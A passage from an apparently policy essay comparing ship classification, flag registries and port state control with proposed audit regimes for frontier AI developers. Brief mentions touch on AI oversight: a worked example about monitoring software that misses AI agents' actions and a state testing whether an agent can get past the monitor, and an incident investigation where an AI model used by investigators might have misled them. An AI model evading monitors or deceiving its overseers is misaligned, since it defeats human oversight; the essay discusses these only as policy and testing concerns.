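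The Russian Register's removal seems a better test of the effect of IACS membership in one respect, because IACS did not remove it for poor inspections. But sanctions also changed which ships it classed, which ports they visited and whether they could buy spare parts, so any worsening in its ships' records since 2022 may have had little to do with the loss of membership.

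## Whether the place of use can reject a weak certificate

The EU can stop Malta from authorizing an incompetent classification society, but it cannot stop Panama or Liberia, whose ships use European ports every day. Under port state control, European countries can inspect those ships on arrival and detain dangerous ones. This lets the country that would suffer from an accident check a certificate that someone else issued.

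### How port inspections work

European maritime authorities signed a first agreement on checking foreign ships in The Hague on March 2, 1978. Two weeks later the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and lost its entire cargo of crude oil. After the spill, governments wanted a stronger system, and in January 1982 fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It now covers 27 maritime authorities, from Canada and most of coastal Europe, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022.

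The memorandum is an administrative agreement, not a treaty. It has more force in the EU because a directive brings its procedures into EU law (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146*, 2025).

Inspectors apply international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions even to ships whose flag state never signed them. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), members give such ships "no more favourable treatment" than others. Because these ships have no certificate under the convention, they must receive at least a more detailed inspection. If a ship falls short, the port must restrict it until it is about as safe as a ship that complies. An owner therefore can't escape a safety convention in European ports by choosing a flag that rejected it.

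An ordinary inspection starts with the ship's certificates and a walk through the bridge, decks, engine room, galley and crew quarters. Inspectors look further if they find clear grounds, such as holes in the deck, to doubt that the ship meets the rules. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection from the start, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. A certificate is thus the port's first evidence of a ship's condition, but inspectors don't have to accept it if what they see contradicts it.

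Inspectors often find that a ship's condition doesn't match its documents. In the fall of 2025, they ran a campaign to check the systems that treat ballast water, which can carry invasive species between ports. Most ships had the right documents, but equipment often didn't work properly and crews didn't always know how to use it (Paris MoU, 2026).

If a defect is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port detains the ship until the owner removes the hazard. The port can also let the ship sail to a repair yard under conditions. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained meanwhile. Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found deficiencies in 60 percent of them and detained ships 688 times, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

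The inspectors are not allowed to work for a classification society or have a commercial interest in the ship or the port. If a ship is detained, its owner must pay for the inspection, or guarantee payment, before the ship can leave. AI developers also pay their auditors, but a shipowner can't choose the inspector or hire a more lenient one the next year.

### What a lenient choice costs the owner

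Members can't inspect every ship on every visit, so a shared database gives each ship a risk profile and updates it daily. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the points that count against a ship:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag in the black list's "medium risk" band | 1 |
| Flag in one of the black list's worse bands | 2 |
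| Classification society rated low or very low | 1 |
| Managing company rated low or very low | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

Five points make a ship high risk. A low-risk ship needs a flag on the white list that has undergone an international audit, a highly rated classification society that the EU recognizes, and a highly rated managing company. It must also have had at least one inspection in the past three years, with no detentions and no more than five deficiencies at any inspection. All other ships are standard risk.

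Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, ports may inspect a high-risk ship five months after its last inspection in the region and must do so after six. The window is 10 to 12 months for standard-risk ships and 24 to 36 months for low-risk ships. Over three years of regular calls, a low-risk ship could therefore be inspected only once, while a high-risk ship would be inspected six times.

A 15-year-old bulk carrier with no detentions and an average managing company has three points, which makes it a standard-risk ship. If its owner switches it to the flag of the Comoros, one of the worst on the black list, it gains two points and becomes high risk. Ports must then inspect it about six times in three years instead of three times.

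Suppose each inspection has a 20 percent chance of ending in detention, an invented figure. Going from three inspections in three years to six raises the chance of at least one detention from 49 percent (1 − 0.8^3) to 74 percent (1 − 0.8^6), and the expected number of detentions from 0.6 to 1.2. If each detention costs the owner $150,000 in lost earnings and fees, the extra inspections cost $90,000 on average over the three years. The lenient flag would still pay if it saved the owner more than $30,000 a year. But a detention also forces the owner to make the repairs, which removes much of the lenient flag's value.

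Repeated detentions can lead to a ban. Under the 2019 text of the memorandum, ports were to refuse a ship after its third detention in 36 months if its flag was on the black list, or in 24 months if it was on the grey list. The rule did not cover ships under white-list flags, which gave owners another reason to prefer a flag with a good record. In the example, the chance of three or more detentions in three years rises from just under 1 percent to about 10 percent.

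A first ban lasts at least three months, a second at least 12 and a third at least 24. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), a notice on the British rules, states that changing a ship's flag or owner doesn't end a ban. The owner can have a third ban lifted only if the ship meets strict conditions, including flying a flag on the white list. If the ship doesn't meet them after 24 months, the ban becomes permanent.

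Bans are rare. Members imposed 45 from 2023 through 2025, 33 of them after multiple detentions and 11 after ships failed to go to the repair yard as ordered. The annual number rose from 15 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. Ships under Panama's flag received seven of the 45, the most of any flag, though Panama also has far more ships than most.

A ship's inspection history follows it to a new flag, so an owner can't erase two recent detentions by re-registering. The managing company's record is easier to avoid. A company with no inspections in the past 36 months gets a medium rating, which adds no points, so an owner could avoid two points by transferring a ship from a badly rated manager to a newly created one. Two points is also the difference between a white-list flag and the worst flags on the black list.

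The choice of classification society matters less under this system than the choice of flag. A poor society counts one point against a ship, and even an average one disqualifies it from low-risk status. One point looks low given how well the choice of society predicted detentions around the Indian Ocean, although European inspectors see different ships.

### The formula behind the lists

Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists according to how often its members detained their ships over the previous three calendar years. A simple percentage would be unfair to small flags, because one unlucky inspection can double their detention rate. The formula therefore allows for chance:

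black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

*N* is the number of inspections. The allowable detention rate, *p*, is 7 percent, and *z* is 1.645, which corresponds to 95 percent certainty. The 0.5 is a standard correction for counting in whole numbers. A flag above the black limit goes on the black list, a flag below the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. A flag with a true detention rate of exactly 7 percent would land on the black list by chance no more than about one time in 20.

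For a flag with 400 inspections, *Np* is 28 and the square-root term is about 5.1. Multiplying 5.1 by 1.645 gives 8.4, and adding the 0.5 correction gives 8.9. The limits are therefore 28 plus or minus 8.9, or 36.9 and 19.1. A flag with 37 or more detentions goes on the black list, and one with 19 or fewer goes on the white list.

| Inspections in three years | White list: at most | Black list: at least |
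|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 detentions (2.0%) | 12 detentions (12.0%) |
| 400 | 19 (4.8%) | 37 (9.3%) |
| 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 84 (8.4%) |
| 5,000 | 319 (6.4%) | 381 (7.6%) |

The grey zone narrows as inspections increase, because chance then has less effect on the detention rate. At a rate of 6 percent, a flag with 5,000 inspections can therefore reach the white list, while a flag with 400 would be on the grey list.

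Below 50 inspections the white limit is negative, so on a strict reading even a flag with no detentions couldn't reach the white list. Paris MoU evidently makes an exception, because the current white list includes Poland and Canada, which had 43 and 35 inspections and no detentions. But a single detention keeps a flag of that size off the list, as it did Morocco, which also had 43 inspections and is grey.

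Flags with fewer than 30 inspections don't appear on any list. Kuwait's ships had 26 inspections and no detentions, but none of them can qualify as low risk because that requires a white-list flag. A state that had just started licensing AI auditors would be in a similar position under such a system, because it would have no record to show whether it was strict.

Chance still decides which list some fleets near the limits are on. South Korea had nine detentions in 219 inspections and is at the top of the grey list, but with eight it would have been on the white list. The Faroe Islands had eight detentions in 225 inspections and stayed on the white list, though a ninth would have moved them to the grey list. They fell seven places to 37th of 40, and their maritime authority responded by increasing its own inspections of Faroese ships, according to its *Faroe Islands remain on the Paris MoU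 White list* (2026). The lists are supposed to prompt this kind of response, because a few poor ships can put the whole fleet's valuable status at risk.

The 7 percent allowance is generous. Members detained ships in only about 4 percent of inspections from 2023 through 2025, so a flag can perform well below average and still be on the white list. Classification societies have an even easier test. It uses the same formula with an allowable rate of 2 percent, but inspectors blamed the society for a detention in only 0.43 percent of cases in 2025.

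Paris MoU will change both tests on July 6, 2027. Under its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will rate high only if its detention rate is below the overall average, and low if its rate is at least twice the average. Inspectors will no longer decide whether the society was at fault. They will link each serious defect to the certificate that covers it and count the detention against the society that issued that certificate. This should make ratings more consistent between inspectors, but a detention may count against a society even when the crew let sound equipment deteriorate after the survey.

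The flag lists will change in a consistent way and be renamed high, medium and low. If the same cut-offs apply to flags, Panama and Liberia would both drop to the medium list on current figures, because their detention rates are worse than average. Together they register almost a third of the world's tonnage. Unless the conditions for low-risk status also change, no ship under either flag could qualify for it.

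### Where the largest open registries stand

The lists that took effect in July 2026 have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The five largest open registries are all white. The table compares their records with those in the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*, which covers ports in Asia and the Pacific and also uses records from 2023 through 2025.

| Registry | Place on the Paris white list | Inspections ending in detention, Paris region | Inspections ending in detention, Tokyo region |
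|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 15th | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Malta | 16th | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Marshall Islands | 21st | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Liberia | 29th | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Panama | 36th | 5.9% | 4.5% |

Panama recently returned to the white list, and its maritime authority welcomed the news (Maritime Professional, *Panama Reinstated on Paris MoU White List*, 2026). While Panama was off the list, even a new, well-run Panamanian ship could not be rated low risk, so its owner faced more inspections because of other owners' bad ships. This was hard on careful owners, but it gave them a reason to register elsewhere or press Panama to remove the worst ships.

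The black list consists mostly of small registries. Inspectors detained 32 percent of the Cameroonian ships they inspected, 29 percent of the Tanzanian ships and 23 percent of the Comorian ships. The other seven flags on the list are St. Kitts and Nevis, Palau, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Belize, Vanuatu and Vietnam. The ten flags together accounted for about 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions.

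Most detentions therefore involve ships under flags with acceptable records. Panama and Liberia alone had 614 detentions in three years, compared with 397 for all ten black-list flags. A port that inspected only ships under suspect flags would miss most dangerous ships, so the risk profile also counts each ship's age, type and managing company.

Among classification societies, 11 rate high, 18 medium and three low. Nine of the 12 IACS members rate high, and the other three, the Croatian, Indian and Turkish societies, rate medium. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which IACS expelled in 2022, also rates high, with no detentions blamed on it in 146 inspections. This supports the register's claim that its expulsion had nothing to do with poor surveys, although few of its ships now visit these ports. The low ratings went to the Bulgarian Register, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping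 and a group labeled "other." Certificates from the "other" group led to a detention in about one inspection in ten.

### Whether inspections made ships safer

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found evidence that inspections lead owners to repair their ships. In their study of Swedish inspections, ships had 63 percent fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Part of the drop may be chance, because a ship found in unusually poor condition will probably look better next time whatever the owner does, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large. Owners may also fix the items the last inspector recorded and little else.

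Finding fewer deficiencies doesn't necessarily mean there will be fewer accidents, because a deficiency can be a missing employment contract as well as a cracked frame. Sabine Knapp and two colleagues matched inspections from 2002 to 2007 with accident records and estimated that inspections did reduce expected losses from accidents.

That estimate is hard to make because ports deliberately inspect the most dangerous ships most often. A simple comparison might show that ships with more inspections have more accidents, even if every inspection made a ship safer. Researchers have to adjust for age, type and other signs of risk, but they can't see everything that makes an inspector suspicious.

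The European rules offer a better comparison. A ship's condition changes little in the months around when it turns twelve years old, but reaching that age adds a point to its risk profile. A ship that already had four points is then inspected twice as often. If such ships then had fewer accidents than similar ships that stayed below five points, the extra inspections would be the likely reason.

The yearly detention rate is weak evidence of whether inspections work. It rose from 2.94 percent in 2020 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and no single type of defect explains the increase. The Paris MoU treats the rise as a possible sign that standards are slipping, but it could also mean that inspectors have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to inspect. The number of ballast water deficiencies rose by 65 percent in 2025, the year of the special campaign, most likely because inspectors were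 looking for them.

Inspections seem to affect which flag owners choose, though not always for the better. Some of the operators who left heavily inspected home flags in Luo and colleagues' study may have moved to a flag with a better record, which is what inspections are meant to encourage. Others may have wanted fewer inspections without improving their ships, and a respectable open registry that didn't look closely at new arrivals would have let them do that.

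The strongest sign that port inspections discipline registries is that the big open registries would lose some of their best customers if they lowered their standards. They compete for owners who trade everywhere, and those owners lose time if the flag has a bad reputation in Rotterdam or Singapore. This doesn't prove that inspections caused the improvement, because insurers, oil companies and cargo owners were also demanding better ships over the same decades.

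### Uneven ports

A ship's chance of detention depends partly on where it calls, as the *Erika*'s very different inspections in Rotterdam and Sardinia showed. Detention rates also differ by region. The Black Sea rate reached 6.78 percent in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The rate may be high because more of the ships there are in bad condition, rather than because inspectors are stricter than those in the Paris region. The war between Russia and Ukraine has also disrupted trade and inspections.

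The same flag can have very different records in two regions. Vietnam is on the Paris black list, with nine detentions in 44 inspections, but on the high list in the Tokyo region, with 96 detentions in 2,470 inspections. South Korea is on the grey list in Europe but has one of the best records in Asia. Sierra Leone is on the grey list in Europe and the low list in Asia, where its ships were detained in almost 14 percent of inspections.

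Some of these differences come from small samples. Others arise because a flag's best ships may work in one region and its worst in another. Either way, an owner with a bad ship can look for a region where the ship's flag still has a good reputation. Inspection authorities share more data than they used to, but a ban from Paris MoU ports doesn't keep a ship out of ports elsewhere.

The Paris MoU's entry conditions give its members some protection against weak inspection by other members. An authority can't join if its own flag had an above-average detention rate in any of the previous three years, and it must show that it has enough trained inspectors. These conditions are sensible because a country that tolerates bad ships under its own flag may not be strict with other countries' ships.

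### The shadow fleet and false flags

Port inspections cover only ships that come into port. A tanker sailing from a Russian port to India can pass close to the coasts of Denmark, Germany and France without European inspectors gaining the right to a routine visit. In its annual report, the Paris MoU warns that such ships may be substandard and fall outside its risk-based system.

These tankers belong to the shadow fleet, which carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela in ways meant to avoid sanctions. The fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Estimates of its size range from several hundred tankers to well over 1,000, depending on which ships they include. By the end of 2025 the EU had barred nearly 600 ships from its ports for their part in Russia's trade, compared with the 45 that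 port inspectors banned over three years for poor condition or disobeying orders.

A port ban has little effect on a ship that had no plans to visit the port. In the earlier worked example, a developer gave up a lenient certificate if enough of the market refused it. But a tanker that sails only between Russia and buyers in Asia loses none of its market when Europe refuses it, so its owner has little reason to pay for a reputable flag or a strict classification society.

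On December 25, 2024, Finnish authorities suspected the *Eagle S*, a tanker under the flag of the Cook Islands, of dragging its anchor across a power cable between Finland and Estonia. They boarded the ship and brought it into Finnish waters, where port inspectors found 32 deficiencies and detained it. The ship had been sailing from Russia to Egypt, and Finnish inspectors would not have boarded it if the cable had not been damaged. A Helsinki court later dismissed the criminal case because Finland lacked jurisdiction.

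Some owners now use false flags, which means they claim a country's registration without having it, often with forged papers or certificates from a website posing as a national registry. In May 2025 the International Maritime Organization announced that Sint Maarten, a Dutch Caribbean territory, has no international ship registry. Inspectors in the Tokyo MoU region had already encountered ships claiming its flag. From 2023 through 2025 they inspected such ships 39 times and detained seven. Tokyo MoU now treats all these ships as fraudulently registered and no longer counts their detentions toward any flag's performance.

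Performance lists don't work against false flags because the country whose flag the ship claims never registered it and can't discipline its owner. Counting the detentions against that country would punish its government for someone else's forgery. Inspectors can still detain the ship if it comes into port, but they have no flag state to report it to, and the owner can invent another registration for the next voyage.

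In May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee decided to write guidance for inspectors who suspect that a ship's registration or certificates are fraudulent. It also called for closer cooperation between countries, because port inspections can't deal with ships that deliberately avoid the ports. Cooperation will be hard because sanctioned ships change flag so quickly. By the time one registry has expelled a ship and told the others, the ship may be sailing under a new name and a flag that nobody has checked.

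## Which maritime safeguards would work for AI auditors

Legislators could adapt six maritime safeguards for AI auditors. The two most useful are probably port inspection, which for AI would be a check by the state where people use the model, and a rule that transfers unresolved findings to a developer's next auditor. Both would work even if the auditor's license came from a lenient state. Legislators could also publish the records of auditors and licensors, have outsiders review auditors' work, make careless auditors pay for harm, and get insurers or customers to refuse weak audits.

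### Findings that follow the developer

A transfer clause for AI could copy the main duties in the IACS procedure. When a developer changed auditors, the old auditor would have to send the new one every open finding, with the evidence and the deadline for fixing it. The new auditor could not sign a report until it had stated the status of each finding. The old auditor should also send the list to the state, so that officials don't depend on the new auditor to report the findings.

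American public companies already follow a similar rule. A company that changes its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days, disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, and ask that auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

No 2026 state law requires such a handover for AI audits, but the Illinois act provides part of one. Its enacted text lets an auditor see the unredacted version of anything the developer has published under the act, including last year's audit report. A new auditor can therefore read the old one's findings in full, but has no duty to follow them up. The right also doesn't clearly cover findings in an unfinished report. California's AB 1405 makes auditors keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least 10 years, but gives the next auditor no right to see them.

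The federal FRONTIER Act would partly achieve the same result. IVOs would report regularly to a federal official, so the government would have the previous IVO's findings whatever the developer told its new one.

Findings about AI models go out of date faster than findings about ships. A corroded deck stays corroded until it is replaced, but a developer may retire a model before its next yearly audit and argue that the finding no longer applies. The clause should therefore attach findings to the developer and its safety practices, not only to one model. Some findings will also be vague. An auditor can easily verify that deck plates have been replaced, but if the finding is "improve testing for biological risks", a lenient auditor could accept very minor changes.

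### A check where people use the model

A state whose residents use a model would need the right to read the full audit report, choose an evaluator to test the model, and restrict the model's sale if the tests went badly. The developer would pay, as the owner of a detained ship does.

Illinois officials will get redacted audit reports and, normally every three months, the developer's summaries of its own assessments of risk from internal use. If officials obtain unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers, the Illinois act exempts them from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold such documents sometimes. A one-sentence amendment could give officials the right to demand them, and the existing exemption would protect trade secrets.

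California's ASSURE bill goes much further, because the state would assign the evaluators and could issue emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order extra assessments but would block states from requiring their own.

US states that can't afford a large staff could share an expert panel like the EU's. The Next Web reports that the EU panel, which has 60 independent experts and was established in June 2026, can issue an alert about a general-purpose AI model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert lets the European Commission investigate, regardless of who audited the developer.

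Testing a frontier model is much harder than inspecting a ship's engine room. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident took six days instead of the planned two. Investigators used an AI model to read more than 70,000 messages among about 1,200 agents, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. States should therefore check only developers with overdue findings or a new auditor.

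### Published records of auditors and licensors

A licensor could publish each auditor's clients and adverse findings, what the auditor didn't test, and any serious problems that emerged after a favorable report. Licensors would also publish how many applicants they had refused and how many licenses they had revoked, so that other states could judge the licensors too.

California will publish part of this in a registry that shows each auditor's qualifications and a description of its methods, without trade secrets. The agency must keep misconduct complaints for as long as the auditor is registered, plus 10 years, and share them with other agencies when enforcement requires it, but AB 1405 does not require it to publish them. SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, does not require IVOs' yearly reports to cover what their audits found or missed.

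According to the text on CalMatters, a California audit report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This list may be the most useful part of the report, since readers could learn a great deal about the auditor from it. But the public may never see it, because the act only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited.

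In Illinois, developers that redact their audit reports must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security permits. A reader may learn that a passage on biological testing is missing without learning whether the tests were any good. Shipping had similar trouble with secrecy. Durr quotes a 1996 trade editorial that asked why the public could not even find out whether a ship was in class, and with which classification society.

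Performance lists like those for ships would not work for frontier auditors, because there are too few audits. Under the Paris MoU's formula, a flag needs about 50 inspections before even a perfect record can count as good. An auditor with two clients, each audited once a year, would need 25 years to reach that number. Licensors should instead publish an account of each serious problem an auditor missed. One miss may be bad luck, so they should explain whether a careful auditor would have found the problem.

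### Outside review of auditors

Outside bodies audit IACS members, and the EU also inspects the classification societies it recognizes. An equivalent safeguard for AI would have people who work for neither the auditor nor the developer repeat a sample of the auditor's tests each year. The licensor should choose these reviewers, since auditors could otherwise shop for lenient ones.

California's laws rely mostly on complaints. SB 813 allows IVOs to be suspended but doesn't require regular inspections. Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, and must give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the registry.

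A developer that received an easy audit is unlikely to complain about it. The auditor's employees might, and AB 1405 sensibly forbids auditors from stopping or punishing them for it. But a state should not have to rely on whistleblowers to find out that an auditor does poor work. The FRONTIER Act's power to order assessments that reproduce an IVO's findings is better, though an official decides whether to use it.

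Reviewers also need the model as it was when the auditor tested it. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. It does not require them to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested, and a developer may have changed the model several times by the time a reviewer arrives.

Unsettled standards are a deeper problem. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available." A reviewer would struggle to fault an auditor for omitting a test that no standard requires. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly. Under the final act, the agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, which is easier but won't create standards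 where none exist.

### Liability for careless certification

After the *Erika* spill, French courts held the classification society RINA financially liable and convicted it of unintentional pollution. They also convicted the oil company Total, the representative of the ship's owner, and the president of Panship, which managed the ship. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the convictions in September 2012, according to IOPC Funds (2019), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills.

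The courts also awarded €203.8 million to public authorities, environmental groups and others. The IOPC Funds break this down into €165.4 million for material damage, €34.1 million for moral damage (losses such as harm to reputation) and €4.3 million for damage to nature itself.

The insurer ITIC reports that the defendants were jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could demand the whole award from any of them. RINA paid €35.8 million, about 7 percent of the estimated €500 million in damage. Court-appointed experts said the corrosion was far beyond what a classification society should accept, and that RINA should have been able to detect it in its 1999 surveys. The experts could judge the corrosion with confidence because shipping has accepted limits for it.

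Spain had no such success after the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker, sank 140 miles off its coast in November 2002. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed the ship since its launch in 1976, so no transfer rule would have helped. Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that ABS owed Spain no legal duty, even to avoid recklessness, because the two had no relevant prior relationship.

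Spain also lost its appeal, but for a different reason. In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left open whether ABS owed Spain a duty and held that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness. Spain had conceded that classification societies were exempt from ordinary negligence claims, so it had to prove more than negligence. It did not appeal again, and the judgment is final, according to ITIC's *PRESTIGE*.

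Some of Spain's evidence came from ABS's own proposals. After the *Erika* sank, ABS said that classification societies needed to tighten their rules immediately. Its proposals included analyzing the structures of older ships for fatigue, which ABS's subsidiary did with a computer program. The other societies rejected, delayed or weakened many of the proposals, and ABS did not impose any of them on its own. The judges noted that no society was then using such a program to survey existing ships, and that following industry custom counted strongly against a finding of recklessness.

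This reasoning weakens the case that lawsuits will discipline AI auditors. An auditor that skipped a test could defend itself by showing that its rivals had skipped it too. If every auditor fears losing clients by demanding more than its rivals, a poor industry custom could protect them all from liability.

Spain also said that the captain of the *Prestige* had faxed a warning about grave defects three months before the ship sank. The fax was addressed to an ABS subsidiary, and the judges found no evidence that it had reached ABS itself. A statute could avoid such disputes by requiring each AI auditor to name an office for safety warnings and treating whatever that office receives as known to the whole firm.

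France sued ABS separately in April 2010 for €67.5 million in clean-up costs, alleging negligence (IOPC Funds (2010)). ABS claimed immunity because its work was closely tied to certification for the Bahamas. The Bordeaux Court of Appeal rejected that defense for ABS's classification work in 2017, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. In February 2025, a Bordeaux court ruled that France had sued too late, more than six years after the spill. France has appealed (IOPC Funds (2025)). An auditor has little reason to fear a claim that could still be in court 22 years after the harm, as this one was.

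Courts elsewhere have also been reluctant to hold classification societies liable. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* describes an English ruling that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of lost cargo, partly because such a duty would add another layer of insurance. In a Dutch case, a vessel capsized because of a corroded bottom that the surveyor should have inspected when a society certified it a year earlier. The Supreme Court held that the safety rules did not protect the owner of the damaged dredging installation against economic loss. People with physical injuries might do better in England, where a court allowed a claim against a body that had certified a light aircraft.

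De Bruyne argues that the risk of liability can make certifiers more careful. The best evidence cited comes from medicine, where Zabinski and Black found more preventable harm to hospital patients after US states capped malpractice damages. This is good evidence that liability can help prevent harm, though a hospital faces many more claims than an AI auditor would.

A statute could let injured people sue an AI auditor for negligence up to a fixed limit, require the auditor to carry insurance for that amount, and remove the limit for gross negligence. EU law treats flag states' claims against classification societies similarly, although De Bruyne criticizes it for leaving "gross negligence" undefined. Following industry custom should not be a complete defense under the AI statute.

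None of the main 2026 measures contains such a clause. The Illinois act sets rules for auditors without making them liable to victims, SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, and the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs broad immunity. Even without immunity, a small evaluation nonprofit could not pay €35.8 million. Liability is therefore useful as a backup to inspections of auditors but cannot adequately replace them.

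### Refusal by insurers or buyers

Without a class certificate, a shipowner will struggle to insure a ship or hire it out. Legislators could create similar pressure by letting state agencies buy frontier models only from developers whose auditors the state accepts, and by requiring insurers that cover those developers to read the full audit report. Neither the Illinois act nor California's two auditor laws do this. SB 813's provision that certain audits are relevant in court gives buyers and insurers only a weak reason to care about them.

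The maritime version works better against missing certificates than against bad ones. De Bruyne points out that insurers, cargo owners and companies that hire ships rely on class certificates instead of inspecting ships themselves. A certificate from a careless classification society may satisfy them as well as any other.

Total had its own procedure, known as vetting, for checking the *Erika*. According to the CML CMI Database, the French courts found that a proper check would have shown the ship was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy periods. An appeal court had excused Total from paying civil damages, but the Cour de cassation reversed this because it considered Total's conduct reckless. Businesses that buy AI might conclude from this that it is safer not to check at all. A law that asked buyers to refuse weak audits would have to say how much checking was enough.

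Customers also have few alternatives to the leading models. A shipper who rejects one tanker can usually hire another of the same size, but a company that has built its products on one developer's model may tolerate a doubtful audit for a long time.

### A developer with three open findings

Suppose it is 2030 and state laws have not changed since 2026. A developer hires Auditor A, a California IVO, for its yearly Illinois audit. Auditor A tells the developer about three problems and sets a deadline for each. The developer ends the contract before Auditor A signs a report and hires Auditor B, which is licensed by a state with low standards.

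| Open finding | Current law | With a transfer rule | With a state check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many employees can copy the model's weights; the deadline has passed | Auditor B may never learn of it | The developer must fix it as Auditor A specified before Auditor B signs | The state tests the new access controls |
| The developer skipped promised tests for biological-weapons risk; due in two months | Auditor B may accept the developer's word | Auditor B must report whether the tests took place and were adequate | The state repeats some of the tests |
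| Monitoring software misses some actions by AI agents; due in six months | Auditor B may not test the software | Auditor B must report on progress and judge the repair | The state tries to get an agent past the monitor |

Under current law, Auditor A has produced no final report for the developer to publish. Auditor B can ask for any material it reasonably needs, but may not know what to ask for. If it has a 30 percent chance of noticing each of the three problems, independently of the others, it has a 34 percent chance of missing them all (0.7^3) and less than a 3 percent chance of finding them all (0.3^3). The developer would break the Illinois act if it knowingly and falsely claimed to have followed its framework, but it could say nothing about the skipped tests until the audit was over.

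The transfer rule removes most of what the developer gained by switching, because Auditor B and the Attorney General both have all three findings from the start. Auditor B can still be lenient about the two findings that are not yet due, for example by accepting a few quick biological tests as adequate.

Illinois would have to impose the rule on every auditor whose report it accepts. If only California imposed it, as a condition of designating Auditor A, then Auditor B could ignore it, much as classification societies outside the IACS scheme can ignore the association's transfer procedure.

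The state check then deals with Auditor B's leniency. It works much better once a transfer rule is in place, because the state's evaluator can use Auditor A's list to decide where to look. Without that list, the evaluator would have to search the whole company for problems and might miss the same ones Auditor B missed.

Auditor B's easy license makes almost no difference here, because the developer could have gained as much from an unlicensed auditor who was equally lenient and ignorant.

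### No port at which to hold a model

Illinois can restrict a model's use, but it can't detain the model as a port can detain a ship, because a developer can copy the file and run it in several states or countries at once.

Illinois comes nearest to detention by barring a large frontier developer from deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer can file one even if its last audit went badly. The Illinois General Assembly's amendment sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, which comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Legislators could come closer to detention by blocking renewal of the statement while an audit finding is overdue and setting a much larger penalty for operating without a current statement.

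Even a complete ban on the model in Illinois would not stop someone in another state from using it to attack an Illinois hospital. Spain was similarly exposed to ships that never entered its ports. It argued in the ABS case that coastal countries can't inspect every passing ship and must rely on classification societies.

Openly released models are harder still to control. The Illinois act counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a large developer must publish its risk summaries by the time it releases such a model. Nobody can recall the copies afterward, and most people who run them fall outside the act because they did not train the model. A large company that trained a downloaded model further might be covered, since the act counts the computing used in the original training run, but the wording is unclear.

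A foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore an Illinois fine. None of the six safeguards would have much effect on such a company, just as port bans have little effect on tankers that carry oil between Russia and Asia.

### Why a few developers may be easier to police

These gaps matter less if most of the danger comes from a few companies that want American customers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois act covers. Neither could easily hide behind a new name or a shell company. The *Erika*, by contrast, belonged to a company registered in Malta, which had handed the ship's commercial management to a Bahamian company and its maintenance to an Italian one.

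Officials could also read every audit in full. If eight developers each produced a 200-page report every year, a small expert team could study all 1,600 pages closely. Port inspectors in the Paris MoU region carried out more than 16,000 inspections in 2025, but a state overseeing so few developers doesn't need statistics to decide where to look.

Large states would have considerable bargaining power if they acted together. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as essentially a national framework, although only Illinois requires an audit. In the earlier worked example, a lenient auditor stopped being worthwhile once more than 15 percent of the market rejected its certificate. On those figures, if sales roughly follow population, the three states together (about 21 percent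 of the US population) could deter a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but California alone (about 12 percent) could not.

The small number of developers also gives each of them power over the states. Detaining a ship inconveniences its owner and a few customers, but suspending a leading AI model could disrupt hospitals, businesses and the state's own agencies, so officials might hesitate even with good evidence. They would be more likely to use a narrower sanction, such as delaying the developer's next release in the state until it completed overdue fixes, and a transfer clause should give them that power.
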